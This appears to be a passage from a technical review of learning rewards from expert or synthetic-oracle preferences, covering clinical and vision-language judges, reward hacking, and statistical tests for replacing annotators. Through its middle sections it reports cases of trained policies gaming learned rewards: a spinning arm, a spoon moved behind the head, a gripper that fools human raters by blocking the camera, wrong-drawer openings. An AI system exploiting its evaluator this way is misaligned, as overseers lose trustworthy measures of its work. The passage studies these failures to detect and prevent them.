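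Asking about decision-making seems less risky for experts, since examiners already assess decisions. A team could test this by asking one group of experts the usual question and another group the new one, and learning a reward from each set of labels. Other experts, with no special training, would then judge complete runs by policies trained on the two rewards. If they preferred the policies from the new question, that question would have improved the measurement, but if they preferred the others, it would have replaced the experts' standard with the model's.

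### Oracles that represent several users

A single oracle also implies that everyone has the same preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 users with different preferences for each of four walking or running robots. For the four-legged robot, a program scores each clip from 0 to 1 on stable posture, steady direction and closeness to a target speed. Each simulated user weights these qualities differently, with weights that sum to 1, and rates a clip as good if its weighted score is above 0.5.

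Suppose a clip scores 0.5 for posture, 0.9 for direction and 0.2 for speed. A user who weights these 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.59 and rates it good, while a user who weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.37 and rates it bad. Both followed their own standard, so neither rating is an error.

Training one policy for everyone would ignore such differences, while training one for each user would leave very few labels per policy and make the policies hard to approve. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. Their method, PREC, therefore sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward for each. It assigns each user to the reward that best explains their ratings, refits the rewards to the new groups and repeats. Users outside a group still have a little influence on its reward, which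 prevents the reward from becoming erratic when the group is very small.

To make the ratings more realistic, Kim and colleagues adapted the five faults from *B-Pref* and applied one at random to each rating, which altered 16% of the ratings at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher. With three or five groups and no noise, PREC satisfied users better on average than a single policy or individual policies. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users, and most of these advantages remained at both noise levels.

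The oracle simulates random error through the altered ratings and real differences in standards through the users' weights. Simulating both at once improves on the single faulty oracle, because a panel of real experts would probably make random errors and also differ in their standards.

But every simulated user cares about the same three qualities, and the program that defines the users also scores their satisfaction. A real expert might judge by something else, such as how the robot would recover from a push. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with people. To base such an oracle on experts, a team could fit a separate set of weights on the three qualities to each expert's labels, then check whether the weights predict that expert's later choices. If they didn't, the three qualities would be the wrong ones, and simulating more users would not fix that.

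### Ratings and corrections

Kim and colleagues simulated ratings of single clips, which contain different information from comparisons. Two clips rated "good" are not ranked against each other, but both have met a standard. The ratings therefore depend on how strict the judge is, even among judges who would rank the clips identically. All 30 simulated users in the PREC experiments had a threshold of 0.5, so the experiments did not test differences in strictness. Giving each user a different threshold would be a simple improvement.

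An oracle could also simulate corrections, in which an expert points out a bad action and suggests a better one. Using the regret rule, the oracle would calculate how much each action lowered the best possible return, then replace the one that lowered it most. For example, if three actions lowered it by 0, 12 and 1, the oracle would correct the second. A human expert might intervene earlier, at the decision that led to the problem, or might not notice the worst action at all. The oracle's corrections would need to be checked against recorded expert corrections, such as the changes physicians make to recommended insulin doses.

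### Vision-language models as judges

The oracles described so far all rely on a formula. A vision-language model, such as the one in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, can instead judge a robot from images or video and a written description of the task. Its judgments depend on its general training and the wording of the request, so it may not apply the standards of a particular profession. Like a person watching a screen, it also cannot see forces, such as the pressure of a tool on tissue.

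To compare the model's judgements with experts', a team would need both to label the same clips. The measured agreement would depend heavily on which clips the team chose. Suppose that in 80% of the pairs one run succeeds and the other fails, and in the remaining 20% both succeed but one is clumsy. A model that recognises success perfectly and guesses about everything else would agree with experts on 90% of the pairs. But it would agree on only 50% of the pairs that depend on skill, which are the ones a team needs an expert to judge.

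### Preferences from clinical notes

Tan and colleagues used a language model to score sepsis patients' discharge summaries. This model has a closer link to experts because clinicians wrote the summaries. It also estimated how relevant each summary was to sepsis treatment. In training, each pair of patients has a weight equal to the difference between their scores multiplied by both relevance values. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance values of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair with scores of 4 and 3 and relevance values of 0.9 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.27.

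The model's scores agreed with clinicians' scores almost as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. However, the reward that Tan and colleagues fitted to the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63 with those scores in held-out patients. The summaries describe the whole hospital stay, while the reward uses 48 measurements and the doses given, up to 48 hours after the sepsis diagnosis. Later events could change a patient's score without appearing in the reward's data. A reward learned from a judge's scores may therefore agree with experts less closely than the judge does.

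The researchers also shuffled the scores among patients and learned a new reward from them. Its correlations with the patients' outcomes were all between −0.12 and 0.12, whereas the original reward had a correlation of −0.57 with death. The scores therefore contributed information. But a reward based only on survival had a correlation of −0.64 with death, so the main advantage of the notes is the information they contain about recovery.

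### Judges with a clinician's reference plan

A language-model judge can also compare a policy's decisions with what a clinician did. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used the records of 950 patients in this way. Their policy, itself a language model, receives a one-line summary of a patient, asks for further details and recommends a first treatment. The judge then receives the oncologist's documented plan and reasons, which the policy never sees. It gives scores from 0 to 5 for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning:

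reward = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − penalties

The penalties are 0.2 for an invalid request and 0.4 for failing to recommend anything. A policy that scores 4, 3 and 5 and makes one invalid request gets 12/15 − 0.2, or 0.6. The judge's score is itself the reward, so there is no separate model fitted to preference labels.

The reference plan gives the judge a real expert decision to work from, but only one for each patient. Chen and colleagues recognise that another oncologist could reasonably choose differently, so they instruct the judge to give substantial credit for clinically equivalent treatments. The judge must then decide what counts as equivalent, which is a question that needs an expert. The policy learns to copy one hospital's habits if the judge is too strict, and gets credit for treatments that an oncologist would reject if the judge is too generous.

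Training raised the average reward of a small language model by 79.6%, to 18.8% above that of GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model. Because the judge produced these scores, they don't show whether oncologists would see the same improvement, and a policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In a preliminary comparison, the policy did about as well as an oncologist, but the researchers treat this result as only suggestive because the comparison covered few cases. It also tested the policy, not the judge. To test the judge, several oncologists would need to score the same plans without seeing the judge's scores.

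In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) had clinicians assess the finished policy on a larger scale. They trained a language model to conduct medical consultations with simulated patients, some of them uncooperative. An automatic judge scored each consultation with a detailed rubric covering diagnosis, treatment, communication and safety. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained model's consultations with the original model's in 97 cases, without knowing which was which.

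The clinicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. They preferred it in 90.7% of cases for the completeness of its questions and in 75.3% for its treatment plan. This is good evidence that training on the judge's scores produced consultations that clinicians preferred, but weaker evidence about the judge's accuracy in any single case, because a judge that is often wrong can still improve a policy if it is right more often than not. Liévin and colleagues could measure the judge's accuracy on the same 97 cases by counting how often it gave the higher score to the consultation that the clinician preferred.

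## How can reward hacking pass an evaluation?

A learned reward can agree with experts on nearly every pair of trajectories they compare and still train a bad policy. An evaluation checks the reward on trajectories the team already has, whereas training searches for the trajectories that the reward scores highest. If the reward badly overrates some behaviour that is rare in the test trajectories, training may find that behaviour and reinforce it.

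### How a reward with 95% accuracy can fail

Suppose an expert ranks 40 recorded flights from 1 (worst) to 40 (best). A learned reward gives the worst flight the highest score but puts the other 39 in the right order. Of the 780 possible pairs, it misorders only the 39 that include the worst flight, so its accuracy is 95% and its TAC is 0.90. A controller that maximises this reward would still choose the worst flight. Testing more random pairs would give a more precise estimate of the accuracy, but the controller would make the same choice.

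How much harm this does depends on how hard the controller searches. Suppose a program draws flights at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward:

| Flights drawn | Chance of keeping the worst flight | Average expert rank of the flight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 12% | 30.1 |
| 10 | 22% | 28.9 |
| 100 | 92% | 4.1 |

A short search improves the result because the learned reward is mostly right. A longer search makes the result worse even though the learned reward of the chosen flight keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. A training algorithm may try thousands of runs, and it can also produce behaviour that no recorded flight contains.

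The same pattern occurs in language models. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a synthetic oracle, a fixed "gold" reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that as the policy moved away from its original behaviour, the gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar curve for a model trained on medical questions. The model's score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its training score climbed to 72%.

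An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, so the best output still scores highest. Errors do harm when they favour behaviour that training can reach.

### Rewards that rely on the wrong features

The classic study of this problem in control tasks is from 2022. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons per task from a synthetic oracle. They tested each reward on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories, then trained policies on it. The figures are averages over three training runs:

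| Simulated task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A weak training algorithm could also have produced these failures, so Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to compare a policy trained on it with one trained on the true reward. In the arm task, the first policy had an average learned-reward return of 45.0, and the second only 3.4. The algorithm had therefore found behaviour that earned a high learned reward. Under the true reward, the first policy did worse, with a return of −42.7 compared with −5.6 for the second.

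The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Good runs in the training data happened to have slightly faster joint movement, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. If the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed, it adds only 0.2 at a speed of 2, which rarely changes which run wins a comparison. At a speed of 100 it adds 10, which may outweigh the rest of the reward. The learned reward could still rank ordinary runs correctly because none of them spun that fast.

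In the feeding task, the recorded runs mostly approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. If the spoon is 5 cm in front of the mouth, both distances are 5 cm, and at the mouth both are 0. But 5 cm behind the mouth, the signed distance is −5 cm, so the reward was higher for moving the spoon towards the back of the head than for feeding the patient.

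Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour, as Bewley and Lecue found in their maze. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the arm policy, but it did not help with feeding, where the reward used a relevant measurement in the wrong way.

Tien and colleagues learned rewards from labels given by several of the faulty teachers in *B-Pref*. Mistakes in the labels made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. With the stochastic and skip teachers, test accuracy was at least as high as with the error-free oracle, but the policies were far worse. EPIC could also be misleading. Rewards learned from faulty labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels when measured on the labelled data, but further away when measured on the behaviour that training produced.

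*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove this ambiguity by asking for the reasons behind preferences. In one example, a robot has to pick up a large box. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward based on colour fits the labels perfectly, but it is higher for the small box when the colours are swapped.

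One method adds a short reason to each label, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent trajectories. Training then makes the preference depend mainly on differences along that direction. Compared with other methods, this improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times under changed conditions and policy performance by up to two times on new tasks. It could suit experts who already write reports, but experts cannot always explain their judgements, and an incomplete reason might make the reward depend on the wrong feature.

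### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

The policy and the reward usually develop together, so a good final policy doesn't show that the final reward could train a new policy from scratch.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this directly in an earlier paper, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it from random starting points, which they call relearning. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to run. A synthetic oracle supplied the labels.

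They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. With more training, the original policies improved but the new ones got worse. Someone who judged the rewards only by the original policies would have chosen the wrong setting.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause was the mix of labelled clips. With 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, so the labels contained little information about the difference between bad and mediocre movement. A new policy needs that information because it moves badly at first. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding labelled clips of poor running, and in their smaller grid tasks more training did not significantly worsen relearning.

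Another cause appeared in one of those grid tasks, which had two rooms joined by a doorway and a true reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies usually stayed there, so the labels barely covered the outer room. The reward network sometimes gave high rewards in places the data didn't cover. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

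Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this task, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. If one network wrongly gives a square a reward of 10 and the other four give it 0, the average is only 2. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so testing them would not have revealed the improvement. But averaging cannot remove an error that all five networks share, and McKinney and colleagues caution that their remedies may not work on a larger scale.

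A relearning failure matters a great deal to a team that plans to reuse the reward for another aircraft or with a better algorithm, but less to a team that only wants the original policy and can discard the reward after training.

### Robots that exploit vision-language rewards

Several 2026 studies found the same kinds of failure in rewards from vision-language models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut and used a vision-language model to detect success. The model often classified the attempt as successful as soon as the robot picked up the nut. During training, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task.

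One remedy uses 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second model repeatedly rewrites the task instruction given to the reward model, keeping a new version only if it improves the reward model's predictions on the demonstrations. The score for each version weights avoiding false successes 100 times as heavily as recognising real ones. The rewritten instructions improved policy learning, but a few demonstrations can't cover every way a later policy might fail.

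*RoboReward* (2026) introduced a model trained to score robot videos. In the paper's own tests on a physical robot, the model closed much of the gap to rewards assigned by people. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) then tested a smaller version on a task where a robot had to move a bowl on a cluttered table. Of the model's 51 reports of success, 45 were wrong, often because the robot had moved another object. Each false report ended the attempt with the highest reward, which reinforced the mistake.

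Robometer, the paper's own model, correctly classified 18 attempts as successes and had no false positives. Training with it raised the robot's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. In a harder task, RoboReward often counted an attempt as a success when the corn had landed near a pot instead of in it, and the robot trained with RoboReward kept dropping corn into the dish rack around the pot.

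Robometer turned out to have a similar weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then used the simulator's records to see what each policy had done. These are the rates before and after training on three different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
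| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's task-completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer on redrawn scenes | 31.3% | 16.0% |

A team that tracked only successes would have seen Robometer's policy improve. Robometer also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success from the original policy's runs above a random failure with a probability of 0.85. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the probability was only 0.54, close to guessing. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and the probability for the rest was about 0.91, so the overall figure still looked good (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

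Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a policy can move from its original behaviour. The new frequency of each run is proportional to:

old frequency × exp(reward / κ)

A smaller κ allows a larger change. On the original policy's runs, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and about 0.18 for other failures. If κ is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, and every run receives its group's average reward, successes rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%. Both groups replace some of the other, low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the average run they can replace.

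Luo and colleagues also applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube while ignoring another cube. Before training, they predicted which of three layouts Robometer would exploit. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and fell to zero in the other two.

The drawer policies also ran on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained groups is about 4 to 25 percentage points. The effect is therefore probably real on hardware, but its size is uncertain, and the study covers only two tasks.

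The last row of the table shows the team's fix. After each simulated run, a program returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the scene and uses Robometer to score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. This method needs no extra labels, but it requires a simulator and a task where unwanted effects are easy to separate from wanted ones, so it wouldn't work for an aircraft that turns too roughly.

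### What oracles and experts miss

A synthetic oracle cannot penalise a fault that its author left out, and it can make a learning method look better than it is if the learner receives the formula's own features, as in the fast-jet study. Tien and colleagues measured how much such help can matter. In the scratching task, the true reward counts a scratch only if the contact point has moved far enough and the force is not too high. The learner had all the measurements it needed to infer this rule, but it failed even with more data and a larger network. Its performance rose sharply when the researchers added a signal for "scratched". In the feeding task, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the task was still possible and the missing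 information had harmed the reward learning.

Experts can notice faults that nobody wrote down, as the air traffic instructors did when they failed Falcon on safety, but they can judge only what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People approved of the apparent grasp, and training reinforced this behavior.

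Christiano and colleagues make clear in the accompanying paper that the judges in that project were not domain experts. Expertise in robotics might have made them more suspicious, but it could not have supplied the missing depth information. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, stresses that people watched from a single viewpoint. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera or a contact sensor might also have exposed the trick.

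An oracle that measured contact between the gripper and the object would have avoided the error caused by the picture, but it might have accepted a crushing grip that a person would reject. Using both kinds of evaluator therefore helps most when they have different weaknesses. If each independently misses 10% of faults, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same faults, adding the second evaluator doesn't help.

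### Checks that can expose reward hacking

Training new policies from scratch catches relearning failures. The team freezes the reward and trains several randomly initialized policies on it, as McKinney and colleagues did, preferably with a second training algorithm too. It also helps to test several learned rewards, because any one may be unusually good or bad. If the new policies do worse than the original, the reward depended on the way it was first trained. If they all do the same wrong thing, detecting the error requires a sound evaluator.

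To catch overoptimisation, the team should then optimise harder than it plans to in practice and track expert ratings along the way. It can save the policy at regular intervals and have experts grade the saved versions in random order, without knowing which came later. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends recording real task measures separately from the training reward. The drawer experiment shows that experts should also record the type of each failure, because a success rate alone would not have shown the rise in wrong-drawer openings.

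Stopping training early can limit the damage, but in the drawer study wrong-drawer failures increased at every stage. When Tien and colleagues penalised policies for leaving the behaviour covered by the labels, performance got even worse. Fresh labels can help, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that repeated retraining with new human feedback brings diminishing gains.

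Changing the conditions catches causal confusion, but only the confusions that somebody thinks to test. The changes should separate features that usually occur together, such as the size and colour of the boxes in the study by Hwang and colleagues. For the feeding robot, the team could start some runs with the spoon beside or behind the patient's head. For a reward that reads instructions, the team could also reword them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is paraphrased.

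Searching for high-reward trajectories can find faults that nobody has anticipated. A program searches for runs with the highest possible reward, and experts watch the top-scoring ones, including several that differ from one another. They should also see how the reward scores a run they consider excellent. In the arm task, one video of the spinning arm, shown with its return of 45.0 and the return of 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, would have exposed the problem that testing on 1,770 pairs did not reveal. In the example with 40 flights, the expert would only need to watch the flight at the top of the list.

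Luo and colleagues propose a less laborious check for known types of failure, before any training. People or a simulator sort the original policy's runs into successes, suspicious failures and other failures. If the suspicious failures have a higher average reward than the runs they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. This prediction was correct in all nine of the team's studies, although the team made two of the predictions after training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 in one training session. At one minute per video, a person would need 2 to 8.5 hours to judge the runs instead of 84.

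Inspecting what the reward depends on can explain a failure and sometimes reveal it in advance. An expert can read a reward tree's rules. For a neural network, Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. The maps showed that the arm's reward rose with joint speed. But a list of the feeding robot's most important inputs would have looked reasonable, because distance to the mouth does matter. The inspector also has to check the direction of each input's effect and whether it holds across the input's full range.

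Finally, the team needs an evaluator that was not used in training, to catch faults that the training labels and the other checks share. Luo and colleagues could count wrong-drawer failures because they used simulator records that the reward model had no access to. For a physical robot, the evaluator could be a group of experts who gave no training labels and can see a second camera view and force readings. The same gripper trick could fool new experts who saw only the original view. Once the team uses an evaluator's verdicts to revise the reward, it needs new cases, and preferably new judges, for the next test.

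## When can a synthetic oracle replace the experts?

Whether a synthetic oracle can replace the experts depends on what the team will do with the judgements. An oracle is enough for finding bugs in code and usually enough for comparing learning algorithms. It can shorten a list of candidate rewards, but the team still needs expert labels to choose the best one. No known study supports approving a controller for real use on an oracle's judgement alone.

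| Purpose | What the oracle must get right | Cost of an error | Can it replace experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | Nothing about the task, as long as its labels follow a known rule | Hours of a programmer's time | Yes |
| Comparing algorithms | Which algorithm would learn better from experts | Months of work on a weaker method | Mostly, with a final test on people |
| Choosing between candidate rewards | Which reward experts would agree with more often | A wasted training run or a worse controller | Only for discarding poor candidates |
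| Approving a controller | Every serious fault, including faults nobody has listed | Injury or death | No, but it can test for known hazards |

### Debugging and comparing algorithms

For debugging, a known answer matters more than a realistic one. If a programmer accidentally reverses the labels, a drone that should fly fast under the oracle's formula will fly slowly, and the mistake will show within one training run. With experts' labels, the team couldn't easily tell whether the code was wrong or the experts preferred slow flying. But an oracle bypasses the screen that experts use, so if the software swaps the left and right clips there, only a test with people will reveal it.

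A team comparing algorithms can use an oracle whose labels differ from the experts', as long as the better algorithm still comes out ahead. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their walker experiments justify using oracles to develop learning methods and to test what each part of a method contributes. They add that results about policy performance don't carry over directly to human labels. The distinction is sensible, but they tried only one way of learning from preferences, so they didn't test whether people and an oracle would rank two methods in the same order.

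A comparison that relies on a synthetic oracle is safer when repeated with several formulas and with oracles that make different kinds of mistakes. In the fast-jet study, the gap between reward trees and neural networks was more than three times as large under one formula as under another.

### Choosing between candidate rewards

An oracle that usually agrees with experts can still rank candidate rewards in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for language models that judge other models, and its argument applies to any judge that picks one of two options.

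Suppose an oracle agrees with experts on 75% of pairs, and two rewards agree with the experts on all of those pairs. Reward A also agrees with the experts on another 3% of pairs, for a total of 78%, and reward B on another 10%, for 85%. Where the oracle and the experts disagree, a reward agrees with either the experts or the oracle, but not both. A therefore agrees with the oracle on 97% of pairs and B on only 90%, so the oracle gives the worse reward the higher score.

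If an oracle agrees with experts on a share r of pairs, its score for a reward can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. The oracle is guaranteed to rank two rewards correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 percentage points when r is 0.9. This is the worst case, in which one reward shares all the oracle's mistakes and the other shares none. A team could easily come close to it by training one candidate on the oracle's labels and the other on experts' labels.

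A team can use a synthetic oracle to discard candidate reward functions that do far worse than the rest, but experts should compare those that remain. If the team skips that comparison and chooses a worse candidate, it may still catch the mistake when experts assess the finished controller.

### Approving a controller

The oracle's main advantage at this stage is that it can check many more runs than experts can. If a controller completes 3,000 independent simulated runs without losing separation between aircraft, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate of such losses is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, in the simulated conditions. Experts would need 1,500 hours to watch that many half-hour exercises.

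But the result covers only the hazard in the oracle's formula. The air traffic agent Falcon kept every aircraft at the required distance and still failed on safety. Experts have to decide which hazards the oracle should check and grade complete runs themselves, because no list will include every fault.

### Comparing the oracle with another expert

Experts disagree with one another, so it is fairer to expect an oracle to agree with an expert about as well as another expert does than to expect perfect agreement. To test this, the team has several experts independently label the same sample of pairs, then compares the agreement between experts with the agreement between each expert and the oracle.

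The sample should come from the behaviour the oracle will have to judge. That includes the final stages of training, where policies may exploit the reward and where, on the walking task, the crowd's agreement with the oracle fell. An invented example shows how an overall figure can hide the problem:

| Pairs of flights | Two pilots agree | The oracle and a pilot agree |
|---|---|---|
| From early training (70% of the sample) | 79% | 84% |
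| From late training (30% of the sample) | 75% | 58% |
| All | 78% | 76% |

The oracle is only slightly better than guessing on the late flights, which most resemble what the finished controller will do, even though it looks almost as good as a second pilot overall. The team should therefore collect enough pairs from late flights to assess the oracle on them separately.

### The alternative annotator test

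Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They developed it for language models that label text and images, and none of their ten datasets involved a control task. The calculation uses only the labels, so it would also work for a formula-based oracle. They recommend at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items, but control tasks may need more items because pairs from the same run aren't independent.

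The test leaves out one annotator at a time. Suppose three pilots and an oracle have labelled 100 pairs of flights, and the evaluator leaves out pilot 1. For each pair, the evaluator counts how many of the other two pilots agree with the oracle and how many agree with pilot 1. If the oracle does at least as well as pilot 1 on 80 pairs, and pilot 1 does at least as well as the oracle on 84, the two are level on 64, which count for both. The test statistic is:

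t = (pilot's share − oracle's share − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and ε is a margin that favours the oracle because its labels are cheaper. The standard deviation of the pair scores is s, where a pair scores 1 if the pilot did better, −1 if the oracle did better and 0 if they tied. In the example, s is about 0.60. With a margin of 0.2, t is (0.84 − 0.80 − 0.2) / 0.06, or about −2.7. The p-value is about 0.005, so the oracle beats pilot 1. The evaluator repeats the test for the other pilots and corrects for the number of tests. The oracle passes if it beats at least half the pilots, which here means at least two of the three.

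The margin can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, partly because experts cost more. With a margin of 0.1, the oracle in the example would have a p-value of about 0.16 and would not beat pilot 1. The suggested values make the test most lenient for expert tasks, where mistakes may be most dangerous. Calderon and colleagues accept other margins if a team can justify them, for example by how serious mistakes would be. For a safety decision, a margin near zero would be easier to defend, and the team should set it before seeing the labels.

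On a dataset of skin-lesion images, every language model that could read images passed the questions about colour but struggled with those about asymmetry and irregular borders. An oracle for air traffic control could likewise pass on questions about coordination but fail on those about safety, so each quality needs its own test.

Passing the test is also little evidence that an oracle handles rare dangers correctly, because every pair counts equally. An oracle that prefers a flight that nearly crashed in one pair out of 100 can still pass on the strength of the other 99. A team can add a separate set of known dangerous runs and reject the oracle if it approves any of them.

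Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a judge look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. If only one expert is available, they suggest testing whether the judge matches that expert better than less qualified people do. For an aircraft oracle, those people might be engineers or student pilots.

### When experts can label only a few runs

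The original test requires the same annotators to label all or nearly all the items, which may be impossible when each expert has only an hour or two. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items.

A program repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each. It measures how well the labels agree, replaces one of the three with the machine's label, and measures the agreement again. The machine passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the draws. The margin is normally a tenth of the humans' disagreement, so if the human labels have an agreement of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.04.

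About 100 items were often enough for the test. Getting three grades for each of 100 half-hour air traffic exercise runs would still take 150 hours of viewing. Across text, image, audio and video datasets, language models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% with the best prompting method for each. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

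Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. They also found that a model can pass by following the larger of two groups with different standards, even if it misrepresents the smaller one. If clinicians follow two schools of treatment, the team should test the oracle against each school separately.

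Both tests examine whether a machine can replace one person. Replacing all the experts goes beyond what they test, because several experts can correct one another's mistakes, while an oracle repeats its own on every label.

### Combining a few expert labels with many oracle labels

A team can use expert and oracle labels together. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use a few trusted labels to measure the error in many cheap ones and correct for it.

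Suppose a learned reward agrees with an oracle on 90% of 5,000 pairs. Experts and the oracle then label another 200 pairs from the same source. On these, the reward agrees with the oracle on 91% and with the experts on 79%, so the oracle's figure is 12 points too high. The corrected estimate is:

90% + (79% − 91%) = 78%

The correction works even if the oracle is badly biased, but the 200 pairs must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the 5,000, so experts can't pick the ones they find interesting. Synthetic trajectories are also a problem. *PERRY* (2025), which estimates a policy's performance from a mixture of real and synthetic trajectories, uses a modified method because the returns are artificial as well as the trajectories.

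The 200 expert labels alone already give an estimate of 79%, so the oracle is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. To find out, score each pair 1 if the reward agrees with the judge and 0 if it doesn't. The variances of the two estimates are:

experts only: 0.79 × 0.21 / 200 = 0.00083

corrected: 0.90 × 0.10 / 5,000 + (D − 0.12²) / 200

D is the share of the 200 pairs on which the oracle-based and expert-based scores differ. If there are no ties, these are the pairs on which the oracle and the experts prefer different trajectories. If D is 18%, the corrected variance is 0.00002 + 0.00083 = 0.00085. The 95% margin of error is then 5.7 points, compared with 5.6 for the experts alone, so the 5,000 oracle labels do not make the estimate more precise.

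D can't be lower than 12% here, because the two agreement rates are 12 points apart. At that minimum, the margin of error falls to 4.6 points, about the same as with 300 expert labels. A less biased oracle could help more. If its agreement rate were 82% on the 200 pairs and similar on the 5,000, and D were 8%, the gain would be about the same as from doubling the number of expert labels.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with the risk that inaccurate cheap labels make the estimate worse. They use a weight λ to mix the two estimates:

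λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × expert-only estimate

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the cheap judge is biased. With D at 18%, the λ that minimizes variance is about 0.48. The estimate is then 78.5%, and combining the 200 expert labels with the judge gives the same precision as about 227 expert labels alone. With D at 12%, the equivalent is about 311 labels.

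### The limit on savings

More oracle labels cannot raise these figures much. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many cheap labels a team adds, they multiply the value of the expert labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the oracle-based and expert-based scores. In the example, ρ² is about 0.12 when D is 18%, which gives a limit of 1.14, and about 0.37 when D is 12%, which gives a limit of 1.59.

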